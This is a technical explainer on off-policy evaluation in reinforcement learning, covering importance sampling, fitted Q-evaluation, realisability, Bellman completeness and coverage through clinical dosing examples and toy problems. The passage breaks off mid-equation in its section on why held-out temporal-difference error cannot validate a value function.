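# Offline policy evaluation when its realisability assumptions cannot be checked

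## What is offline policy evaluation, and what does it have to assume?

Offline policy evaluation, often called off-policy evaluation (OPE), estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only data collected under a different rule. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each choice affects what comes next. Medical statisticians have long worked on a closely related problem, predicting from trial data or health records how patients would fare under a given treatment plan. Such estimates are needed where trying out the new rule would be expensive, risky or unethical. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) lists healthcare, recommendation systems, education, dialogue systems and robotics as areas of application.

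Insulin dosing after heart surgery is a typical case. Intensive-care staff repeatedly check a patient's blood glucose and adjust the dose, and the hospital records the readings, doses and outcomes. Suppose a program trained on such records recommends doses that often differ from the clinicians', and the hospital has to decide whether to switch to it. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents such a program, GLUCOSE. Its developers estimated its performance from records alone, using an internal test set and an external dataset. No patient in either set had received insulin on the program's advice, so the developers were estimating the results of courses of treatment that never took place.

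### The setting and its notation

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the patient is in a state $s_t$, which here consists of a glucose reading, body weight, hours since surgery and other drugs. Someone chooses an action $a_t$, here a dose. The patient then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and there is a reward $r_t$, say 1 if glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL until the next check and 0 otherwise. "Markov" refers to the substantive assumption that the probabilities of each reward and each next state depend only on the current state and action.

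A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, $\pi_D$, is the one that was acting while the logs accumulated; in a hospital it is whatever mixture of protocol and judgement the staff followed. The target policy $\pi$ is the candidate. Its value is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the average total reward if the target policy made every decision, starting from the usual mix of patients. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: at $\gamma=0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of its face value. The whole exercise is an attempt to estimate the single number $J(\pi)$.

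Most methods get there through the Q-function,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],$$

which is the expected total reward after giving dose $a$ to a patient in state $s$ now and following the target policy from then on. Anyone who had it could read off $J(\pi)$ by averaging $Q^\pi$ over starting states and the target policy's first actions. The Q-function also obeys the Bellman equation,

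$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,\Big|\,s,a\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words: the value of a choice equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The equation ties a long-run quantity to single transitions, and single transitions are what logs contain.

One more object matters later. The occupancy

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

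is the discounted share of time that the target policy spends in each state-action pair. Weighting the average reward $r(s,a)$ of each pair by its occupancy gives the value again: $J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a toy problem that makes these definitions easy to check. It has one state, which always returns to itself, and two actions, which the behaviour policy chooses with equal probability. Suppose action A has reward 1, action B has reward 0, the target policy always chooses A, and $\gamma=0.95$. Then $Q^\pi(A)=1/(1-0.95)=20$ and, by the Bellman equation, $Q^\pi(B)=0+0.95\times 20=19$. The occupancy is 1 on A and 0 on B, and $J(\pi)=20$.

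### What a held-out test does for a classifier

In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that fits a rule to labelled examples, nobody needs much theory to find out how good the rule is. Take a classifier $h$ that reads X-rays, and 10,000 labelled images $(X_i,Y_i)$ that its developers kept aside. The held-out error rate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[Y_i\neq h(X_i)]$$

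is a plain average of independent terms, so it is an unbiased estimate of the true error rate. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) bounds the gap by $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence that comes to 1.4 percentage points.

The test images must be independent draws from the population of interest, but the bound assumes nothing about $h$, which may be a neural network, a straight line or a random guess. If no model in the family the developers chose predicts well, they will learn this from the high error rate on the test images.

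This works because any answer can be scored against the image's label. A treatment record shows only what followed the dose the nurse gave, not what would have followed a different one. A different dose at nine o'clock would also have changed the patient's condition at ten, and the records may not include any patient in that condition. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) note in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that the analyst has no data directly associated with the new policy. If the hospital could run the policy on real patients, it could average the results, and the problem would be as easy as the classifier's.

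### Importance sampling

There is one way to recover most of the classifier's guarantee. Importance sampling keeps the logged trajectories and reweights each by how much likelier the target policy was to produce it than the behaviour policy. Write $\rho_t=\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step $t$. A trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps then contributes its discounted total reward times the product of its ratios,

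$$\mathrm{IS}(\tau)=\rho_0\,\rho_1\cdots\rho_{H-1}\,\big(r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}\big),$$

and the estimate of $J(\pi)$ is the average of $\mathrm{IS}(\tau)$ over the logs. The unknown chances of moving from state to state appear in both trajectory probabilities and cancel, which leaves only the two policies. The estimate is unbiased provided that the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and that the behaviour policy could take every action the target policy might take. It needs no model of the patient and no family of functions. In one-step problems, such as choosing which news article to show a visitor, companies use it routinely.

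Over many steps, the product of ratios can vary enormously. In the toy problem, the ratio is $1/0.5=2$ each time the coin picked A and 0 each time it picked B. If the process stops after 20 steps, a trajectory has nonzero weight only if the coin picked A every time. This happens on average once in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, trajectories, and such a trajectory has a weight of 1,048,576. The true 20-step value is 12.8. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 trajectories. With probability of about 99.9%, no trajectory matches and the estimate is exactly 0. In about one in a thousand such datasets, one trajectory matches and the estimate is roughly 13,450. The estimates average to the true value across datasets, as unbiasedness requires, but the analyst has only one dataset.

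Jiang and Xie give the general rate. If no single-step ratio exceeds $C_{\mathcal A}$, the error after $n$ trajectories is of order

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(C_{\mathcal A})^H}{n}\log\frac1\delta},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The horizon sits in the exponent. A target policy close to current practice escapes the worst: with single-step ratios of at most 1.05, the largest weight over 20 steps is about 2.7. But a hospital rarely needs a study to learn that a nearly identical protocol would perform nearly identically.

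Refinements to importance sampling help only a little. Stepwise importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so in the toy problem half of the trajectories inform the first reward, but still only one in a million informs the twentieth. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate from becoming extremely large, but it still needs matching trajectories. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of low blood pressure during surgery, the researchers found even the weighted version unstable on long cases, so they compressed the cumulative ratios with a logarithm and a softmax. This makes the estimate more stable, but the proof of unbiasedness applies only to the raw ratios. Yin and colleagues note that no estimator can avoid the exponential data requirement in general for large state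 spaces without further assumptions.

### Fitting a Q-function instead

The 1,000 trajectories in the toy problem contain 20,000 actions chosen by coin toss, about 10,000 of them A. They show that A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, which is enough to work out the value of always choosing A. Importance sampling doesn't use this information because it treats each sequence of actions separately, even though all the sequences pass through the same state. Under the Markov assumption, an analyst can pool the data from every occurrence of a state-action pair, then link the resulting estimates with the Bellman equation.

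A table of averages is enough when there are at most a few hundred states. Intensive-care patients vary far more than that, and a given combination of readings may occur only once in the archive. The analyst therefore has to generalise between similar patients, and does so by choosing a function class $\mathcal F$, the set of functions from which the estimate must come. The class might contain all linear functions $f(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ of chosen features $\phi$, or all the functions that one neural network can represent as its weights vary.

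Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is the usual way to pick a member of the class. It uses logged transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ and works as follows.

1. Start from some function in the class, for instance $f_0=0$ everywhere.
2. For each logged transition, compute a target $y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')f_{k-1}(s',a')$. The reward and the next state come from the record. The next action comes from the target policy, whatever the clinician went on to do.
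3. Find the function in $\mathcal F$ that best predicts $y$ from $(s,a)$ by least squares, and call it $f_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until further rounds change little, or for a fixed number of rounds $K$.
5. Average $f_K$ over the starting states and the target policy's first actions. The result is the estimate of $J(\pi)$.

In the toy problem, the first round gives $f_1(A)=1$ and $f_1(B)=0$. The second gives $f_2(A)=1+0.95\times1=1.95$ and $f_2(B)=0.95$. Each round includes the reward from one more step, so after 20 rounds $f_{20}(A)$ is 12.8, the 20-step value that importance sampling estimated so poorly. After 100 rounds it is 19.9, and the limit is the true value, 20.

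Clinical researchers now rely on fitted Q evaluation (FQE). *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses it to compare a learned steroid policy with the clinicians' own, after splitting the data 8:2 into training and validation sets, and repeats the comparison on an external database. The GLUCOSE developers also used FQE, and computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling their patient episodes 10,000 times.

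### What the fit takes for granted

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) divides the theory's usual assumptions into representation assumptions, which concern the function class, and coverage assumptions, which concern the data.

The basic assumption about representation is realisability, which means that the true function is in the class, $Q^\pi\in\mathcal F$. If it isn't, the class is misspecified. For example, very high and very low glucose readings are both bad, so the true value rises and then falls as glucose increases. A class that contains only straight lines is therefore misspecified, but an analyst who uses it will still get a fitted line and a definite estimate of $J(\pi)$.

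More data does not remove the error caused by a misspecified function class. Yin and colleagues summarise the squared error of several estimators for problems with finitely many states. For FQE under realisability, it is of order $H^2\tau_s\tau_a/n$, where $\tau_s$ and $\tau_a$ are the largest ratios of target-policy to behaviour-policy state frequencies and action probabilities, respectively. In the 20-step toy problem this is $400\times1\times2/n$, so 1,000 trajectories give an error of about 0.9 on a total of at most 20, ignoring constants. Misspecification adds a $\text{bias}^2$ term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. Importance sampling has no such term, but its error is exponential in $H$ in both cases. FQE's variance is more manageable, but it relies on the function class being correctly specified.

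Confidence intervals from resampling measure how far the estimate moves when the sample of patients changes. They do not show whether the realisability assumption holds. Every resample is fitted with the same function class, and an error that all 10,000 fits share does not widen the interval.

The standard guarantees for FQE assume Bellman completeness as well as realisability. Bellman completeness means that applying one Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. Without completeness, the repeated regressions can be unstable. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) starts from this problem.

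On the data side, the reason for needing coverage comes out of an exact identity. Call the amount by which a candidate $f$ violates the Bellman equation at a pair $(s,a)$ its Bellman error there. If $J_f(\pi)$ is the value one would read off from $f$, then

$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\text{Bellman error of } f \text{ at } (s,a)\big].$$

(The candidate $f=0$ in the toy problem has Bellman error $-1$ at A, and $-1/0.05=-20$ is exactly how far it falls short.) The average runs over the target policy's occupancy. The regression, though, keeps errors small on average over the logged pairs, where the clinicians went. To carry a bound from one distribution to the other, the theory assumes a limit on the density ratio, the target policy's occupancy divided by the frequency of the same pair in the data, $d^D$:

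$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}<\infty.$$

Another name for this bound is the concentrability coefficient. In the toy problem it is $1/0.5=2$ however long the process runs, where importance sampling faced $2^{20}$. For a close relative of FQE that minimises Bellman error directly, Jiang and Xie prove under Bellman completeness that the error in $J(\pi)$ is at most of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

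with $|\mathcal F|$ the number of functions in the class and $n$ now counting transitions. The exponential has gone.

A structured function class can loosen the coverage requirement further. If the functions are linear in a few features, the data only need to vary in every feature direction the target policy uses, and the estimate may come with a guarantee even where $C_\pi$ is infinite. That guarantee depends on the linearity assumption being true. For example, a straight line fitted to doses of two to six units gives the right value for ten units if the true relationship is linear, but if that relationship bends at seven units, the data contain no sign of it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise says that offline evaluation helps to choose among policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logged data do not support.

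An analyst cannot check realisability the way one checks a classifier, by measuring its error on held-out data. As van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) observe in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, the errors of fitted Q-functions and density ratios cannot be directly evaluated on held-out transitions. An analyst can sometimes refute realisability by showing that every function in the class violates the Bellman equation in some region with plenty of records. Even then, the problem might be a state description that leaves out something relevant, rather than the function class.

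The analyst generally cannot check coverage by computing $C_\pi$, because the occupancy $d^\pi$ depends on how patients respond to doses, which is unknown. With few states, the analyst can use an upper bound instead. No occupancy exceeds 1, so $C_\pi$ is at most one divided by the frequency of the rarest pair. Failures of coverage are easier to detect, since a target policy that opens with doses missing from the archive fails at the first step. Both groups of assumptions also rely on there being no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the records influenced both the dose and the outcome. Randomised logging guarantees this by design, but ordinary hospital records do not.

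| Assumption | Concerns | What the logs can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Realisability: the true Q-function is in the class | Functions | Cannot confirm. Can refute in some cases, if every function in the class visibly violates the Bellman equation. |
| Bellman completeness: updates stay in the class | Functions | Cannot confirm. Can refute with one function whose update a richer class predicts better on held-out data. |
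| Markov state: earlier history adds nothing | Data | Cannot confirm. Can refute if history improves predictions of the next state or reward. |
| Coverage: the density ratio has a modest bound | Data | Can confirm when there are few states, rarely otherwise. Can refute when early actions of the target policy are missing. |
| No hidden confounding | Data | Neither. |

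## Why is it not enough that the function class contains the truth?

In ordinary least-squares regression, if the function class contains the true function, the fit converges to it given enough data. Realisability alone does not give fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) the same guarantee, because FQE runs a sequence of least-squares regressions, each with a different target function.

The Bellman update $\mathcal T^\pi f$ of a function $f$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $f$ in place of $Q^\pi$. In round $k$ the regression targets average to $\mathcal T^\pi f_{k-1}$, so the regression should recover that function. Realisability puts $Q^\pi$ in the class. Since $\mathcal T^\pi Q^\pi = Q^\pi$, this guarantees that the regression is well specified only when the previous estimate was already correct. Otherwise $\mathcal T^\pi f_{k-1}$ may lie outside the class. Least squares then returns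 the nearest function in the class, and the next round builds its targets from that approximation.

Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring $\mathcal T^\pi f\in\mathcal F$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$. The requirement covers every function in the class because nobody knows in advance which ones FQE will produce along the way. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) explains that completeness, roughly, keeps approximation error from multiplying from one stage to the next.

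### Divergence with the true function in the class

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives an example with two states and no decisions, so a value function depends on the state alone. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The function class has one parameter, $\theta$, with $f(1)=\theta$ and $f(2)=2\theta$. It contains the true value function, at $\theta=0$.

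Suppose half of the records start in each state. Both states lead to state 2, whose current estimate is $2\theta$, so every record has the target $2\gamma\theta$. The next parameter $\theta'$ minimises

$$(\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2+(2\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2,$$

which gives $5\theta'=6\gamma\theta$, or $\theta'=\tfrac{6\gamma}{5}\theta$. When $\gamma$ exceeds $5/6$, each round moves the estimate further from the truth. At $\gamma=0.95$ the multiplier is 1.14, so a start at $\theta=1$ leads to about 14 after 20 rounds and about 490,000 after 100. A start at exactly zero would stay there, but noise in the logged rewards will generally push the estimate off zero, and then the growth begins.

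The divergence arises because the update of $(\theta,2\theta)$ is the flat function $(2\gamma\theta,2\gamma\theta)$, while every function in the class doubles from state 1 to state 2. The fitted function is therefore too low at state 1 and too high at state 2, and the next targets for both states are computed from its value at state 2. Jiang and Xie stress that the divergence occurs even with infinite data, exact minimisation, a one-dimensional linear class and exact realisability.

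The multiplier also depends on the share $p of records that start in state 1. It equals $\gamma(4-2p)/(4-3p)$, which at $\gamma=0.95$ drops below 1 once $p$ is under about 18%. The process visits state 1 at most once, so a dataset with half its records there is quite unlike what the process generates. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* attributes the instability to this mismatch. A Bellman update shrinks the distance between two functions when distance is weighted by the target policy's occupancy, but the regression weights it by the data distribution, so the two steps together may not shrink it.

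The remedy proposed there is to weight each record by a density ratio. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.95$, this cuts the weight on state 1 from 50% to 2.5% and the multiplier from 1.14 to 0.956. The gain was more modest in a simulated pole-balancing task with estimated weights, where mean absolute error fell from 6.00 to 5.15 and the weighted version did better on 44 of 50 datasets. The weights depend on the unknown occupancy, so the analyst also has to estimate them, using a second function class.

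### A small misspecification, amplified

Convergence to a wrong answer is harder to notice than divergence, which produces implausible estimates such as 490,000. Setting $\gamma=0.8$ lowers the multiplier to 0.96. If state 1 also has a reward of 0.01, the true values are 0.01 and 0, and no $\theta$ produces both. The best compromise, $\theta\approx0.0033$, is off by about 0.0067 at each state, so on most scales the class would count as very good.

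FQE's update is now $\theta'=0.96\,\theta+0.002$. It converges to $\theta=0.05$, which gives estimated values of 0.05 and 0.10. The estimate for state 2 is wrong by 0.1, fifteen times the best achievable error.

The least-squares temporal-difference method (LSTD) reaches the same answer without iterating. It solves for the $\theta$ that makes the temporal-difference residual, $r+\gamma f(s')-f(s)$, average to zero when weighted by the feature $\phi(s)$:

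$$\mathbb E_D\big[\phi(s)\,(r+\gamma f(s')-f(s))\big]=0.$$

*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, 2025) shows that fitted-Q and temporal-difference methods with linear functions solve the same linear system iteratively, but converge under different conditions. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo and Bartlett, 2022) proves that LSTD succeeds under strictly weaker conditions than the fitted-Q method.

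At $\theta=0.05$ the residual is $0.01+0.08-0.05=0.04$ in state 1 and $0.08-0.10=-0.02$ in state 2. With weights 1 and 2, the residuals cancel. The fit is therefore perfect by the method's criterion, and new records from the same source would give the same result. In this deterministic example, an analyst could still look at the two residuals separately. When next states are random, each record mixes the residual with noise, which causes the double-sampling problem discussed in the next section.

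The factor can also exceed fifteen. The solution is $\theta=0.01/(5-6\gamma)$, so at $\gamma=0.83$ the estimate for state 2 is 1.0, or 150 times the best achievable error, even though the class and the true values have not changed.

Miyaguchi (2021), in *Asymptotically Exact Error Characterization of Offline Policy Evaluation with Misspecified Linear Models*, derived what this error amounts to in general. Provided that the linear system has a unique solution in the limit of large data, the error in $J(\pi)$ tends to

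$$-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_D\big[R_B\,R_\chi\big],$$

where $R_B$ is the part of the Bellman equation that the fitted function leaves unsatisfied and $R_\chi$ is the part of the density ratio that the features cannot express. For a process that starts in state 1, with $\gamma=0.8$, the density ratio is 0.4 at state 1 and 1.6 at state 2. The closest multiple of the features is 0.72 and 1.44, so $R_\chi$ is $-0.32$ and $0.16$. Multiplying by the residuals 0.04 and $-0.02$, averaging and scaling gives 0.04, which is exactly the gap between the estimate 0.05 and the true 0.01. The product form means that an analyst with misspecified features can be lucky: the error vanishes if the features happen to capture the density ratio, even when they miss the Q-function.

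### From the Bellman error to the standard bound

The previous section stated an identity linking the error in $J(\pi)$ to the Bellman error $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$. It follows from bookkeeping. Under the occupancy $d^\pi$, a share $1-\gamma$ of the weight sits on the first step, and the rest is a discounted copy of wherever the process goes next. For any function $f$, therefore,

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f(s,a)]=(1-\gamma)J_f(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f(s',\pi)],$$

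where $f(s',\pi)$ averages $f$ over the target policy's actions in $s'$. Solve this for $J_f(\pi)$ and subtract $J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[r]$. What remains on the right is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal T^\pi f]$, as the identity states.

In the misspecified example, the Bellman errors are $-0.04$ and $0.02$ (the residuals with their signs reversed), and the occupancy is 0.2 on state 1 and 0.8 on state 2. The occupancy-weighted average of the errors is 0.008, and dividing it by 0.2 gives 0.04 again. The errors cancel under the weights LSTD uses but not under the occupancy weights, which determine the policy's value.

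Turning the identity into a guarantee requires an estimator whose Bellman error is small on the data. Jiang and Xie use one that minimises a corrected loss. For a candidate $f$, with targets $y=r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, the loss is the squared error of $f$ in predicting $y$, minus the squared error of the best predictor of $y$ in the class. The subtraction is meant to remove the error that random next states add to the first term.

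1. By the identity, the error in $J(\pi)$ is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ times the average Bellman error under $d^\pi$. This step uses the Markov assumption and nothing about the class.
2. The absolute value of that average is at most the root-mean-square Bellman error under $d^\pi$. This holds always, though it throws away any cancellation between positive and negative errors.
3. Moving from $d^\pi$ to the data distribution costs a factor of at most $\sqrt{C_\pi}$, where $C_\pi$ is the largest density ratio. Coverage enters here.
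4. Realisability ensures that some function in the class, namely $Q^\pi$, has a loss near zero, so the minimiser's loss is near zero too.
5. Completeness ensures that a small loss means a small Bellman error. The best predictor of $y$ over all functions is $\mathcal T^\pi f$, and the subtraction is right only if the class contains it.
6. With $n$ independent transitions, the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is then of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n}$.

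Putting the steps together gives the bound stated in the previous section.

Only steps 4 and 5 of the argument fail in the two-state example. Coverage is excellent, with $C_\pi=1.6$. But the LSTD solution is the best predictor of its own targets within the class, so its corrected loss is zero even though its Bellman errors are nonzero.

For FQE the same reasoning applies round by round. After $K$ rounds that start from $f_0=0$, the estimate misses the $K$-step value by

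$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{d_t^\pi}\big[f_{K-t}-\mathcal T^\pi f_{K-t-1}\big],$$

where $d_t^\pi$ is the target policy's distribution at step $t$. Each term is the error of one regression. Completeness keeps all of them small when data are plentiful, and the data now have to cover every $d_t^\pi$ separately. Rewards after step $K$ add an error that shrinks like $\gamma^K$.

When completeness holds only approximately, the usual analysis adds an error term that no amount of data removes. It is $\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathcal I_{\mathcal F}$, where $C$ measures coverage and $\mathcal I_{\mathcal F}$, the inherent Bellman error, is the largest distance from any update $\mathcal T^\pi f$ to the class:

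$$\mathcal I_{\mathcal F}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \lVert g-\mathcal T^\pi f\rVert_D.$$

### A larger class can violate completeness more

In supervised learning, the usual way to fix a poor fit is to enlarge the function class. The best function in the larger class is at least as close to the truth as before, though variance increases. But enlarging the class can destroy completeness, because each added function brings a new update that the class must also contain.

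In the zero-reward version of the two-state example, enlarging the function class can either break or restore completeness. The class containing only the zero function includes the truth and is complete, because the update of zero is zero. If the class is enlarged to all functions $(\theta,2\theta)$, completeness fails at every $\theta$ except zero. If it is enlarged again to all functions on the two states, completeness returns. For the class of functions $(\theta,2\theta)$, the violation also grows with the permitted range of $\theta$. At $\gamma=0.8$, the inherent Bellman error is about 0.5 if $\theta$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, and about 5 if it ranges from $-10$ to 10.

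The number of parameters does not determine whether FQE converges. The constant functions $(c,c)$ also form a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. Both states lead to the same next state with the same reward, so every update produces another constant function and the class is complete. Each round of FQE then multiplies $c$ by $\gamma$, and FQE converges for any discount factor.

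Choosing such a class requires knowing something about how the environment moves between states. Jiang and Xie describe one well-studied case, the linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features. The update of any function is then linear in those features, so the linear class is complete. They also give a recipe for an analyst who can list candidate models of the environment. The analyst starts with a class, adds the updates of all its members under every candidate model, and repeats this step about as many times as the effective horizon. The class grows only mildly if the list is short, but the true environment has to be on the list. An analyst who enlarges a neural network to improve an FQE estimate has neither kind of knowledge, and cannot assume that the larger network is safer.

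### How much amplification is unavoidable

LSTD turned an error of 0.0067 into one of 0.1, and a better method might have done less damage. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, worked out how much less. They give the analyst unlimited data, so that sampling error disappears, and define the approximation factor as the estimator's error divided by the error of the best linear function. Least-squares regression has a factor of 1. For LSTD, with errors measured at the worst state and features scaled to length at most 1, they prove

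$$\text{factor}\ \le\ 1+\frac{1+\gamma}{\sigma_{\min}(A)},\qquad A=\mathbb E_D\big[\phi(s)\,(\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s'))^\top\big],$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest singular value of $A$. This matrix multiplies $\theta$ in LSTD's equation, so when it is nearly singular the data barely pin $\theta$ down. In the two-state example $A$ is a single number proportional to $5-6\gamma$, which vanishes at the same $5/6$ where FQE begins to diverge. A sharper form of the bound comes to exactly 15 at $\gamma=0.8$, the amplification found above.

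Their lower bound applies to every estimator. For discount factors above a constant no larger than 0.7, and for any sufficiently small $\sigma_{\min}(A)$, they construct three processes such that every estimator has a factor of at least $\frac12+\gamma/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ on at least one of them. This is within a factor of two of LSTD's guarantee. The idea is easiest to see in a related construction, where two processes generate identical data but have different value functions, one of which is exactly linear. An estimator that returns the linear function is badly wrong on the other process, and an estimator that returns anything else has an infinite factor on the process where the linear function is correct.

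The optimal factor depends heavily on what the data contain. If the records include every state and the analyst can tell the states apart, unlimited data determine the whole process and the optimal factor is 1. If the records still include every state but the analyst sees only the features, states with equal features are indistinguishable, and the optimal worst-state factor is $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.8$ and 40 at $\gamma=0.95$. The method that attains this factor treats each distinct feature vector as one state and estimates rewards and transitions between them, so the amount of data it needs grows with the number of distinct vectors. It therefore helps little with intensive-care records, where hardly any two patients share all their readings.

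When errors are instead averaged over the data distribution, the factor also depends on whether logged states lead to states missing from the logs. Amortila and colleagues show that if $A$ is singular, the factor can be infinite even when logged states lead only to other logged states and the class fits them perfectly.

These theorems concern the value function across states, which is harder to estimate than the single number $J(\pi)$. They are also worst-case statements, and the error may be much smaller for a given hospital's process. But they rule out a general method that returns nearly the best function in the class for every process. An analyst who has reason to believe that the class contains a function within 1% of the truth therefore cannot conclude that the estimate is also within 1%.

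### Between realisability and completeness

In 2019 it was still an open conjecture that realisability and coverage are not enough. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, called the necessity of completeness "still a mystery". A proof, covered in a later section, followed in 2021. It concerns extreme cases, so a condition milder than completeness may be enough in ordinary ones.

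Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, keeps exact realisability and measures how badly completeness fails. The measure is

$$\beta=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{\lVert g-\mathcal T^\pi f\rVert_D}{\lVert f-\mathcal T^\pi f\rVert_D},$$

the largest fraction of a function's Bellman error that the class fails to capture. It is 0 under completeness and never exceeds 1, since $g=f$ is always available. The inherent Bellman error takes the worst function in the whole class, including functions nowhere near the truth. Zanette's observation is that the part of the update outside the class shrinks along with the Bellman error as the estimate improves. For the minimiser of the corrected loss, the error in $J(\pi)$, with rewards between 0 and 1, is then at most

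$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Incompleteness now slows the estimate's convergence instead of adding a permanent error. With $\beta=0.7$, the bound is about three times the bound for the complete case, and more data will make up the difference. At $\beta=1$, the equations that these methods solve can have several solutions, and the data do not determine which is correct.

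The measure gives mixed results on the two-state example. The last column below is for the zero-reward version, because the bound requires realisability. The two columns before it are for the version with a reward of 0.01.

| $\gamma$ | FQE multiplier per round | LSTD value of state 2 (truth: 0) | Worst error relative to best in class | $1/(1-\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
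| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 15 | 130 |
| 0.83 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 150 | 13,800 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | −0.029 | 4.3 | 16 |

At $\gamma=0.8$, the class contains the truth and $\beta$ is below 1, so enough data will give an accurate estimate. But an error bound 130 times larger requires roughly 17,000 times as many records to reduce to the same level. At $\gamma=0.95$, the error bound is a tolerable 16 times larger, but FQE still diverges. Zanette's bound applies to FQE's limit if it exists, but doesn't provide an efficient way to find the solution if FQE diverges.

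The relaxation also does not help in the misspecified case, because the proof assumes that the class contains $Q^\pi$ exactly. Zanette notes that $\beta$ can in principle be computed, but its definition involves the update $\mathcal T^\pi f$ of every function $f$ in the class. Evaluating those updates exactly requires the transition probabilities, and an analyst who knew them would not need logged data.

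## Why can held-out data not test a value function directly?

The Bellman update $\mathcal T^\pi f$ averages over every next state that could follow an action, but a logged record contains only one of them. An analyst can still form a one-sample estimate of the update, $y_f=r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, from each held-out record. The average of $(f(s,a)-y_f)^2$ over those records is the squared temporal-difference (TD) error. As with a classifier's held-out error, an analyst can compute it for any candidate without choosing a function class, but it can rank a wrong value function above the true one no matter how many records there are.

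### The noise term depends on the candidate

Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$. Then $f(s,a)$ is a plain number, while $y_f$ varies with the reward and the next state and has mean $\mathcal T^\pi f(s,a)$. The expected squared distance from a fixed number to a random quantity is the squared distance to its mean plus its variance. Averaging over the logged pairs gives

$$\mathbb E_D\big[(f-y_f)^2\big]=\mathbb E_D\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]+\mathbb E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_f\mid s,a)\big].$$

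The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which is zero for $Q^\pi$. The analyst wants to estimate that term alone but gets an estimate of the whole right-hand side.

Ordinary regression has the same decomposition. For a model $h$ that predicts a label $Y$ from $X$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(h(X)-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(h(X)-\mathbb E[Y\mid X])^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big],$$

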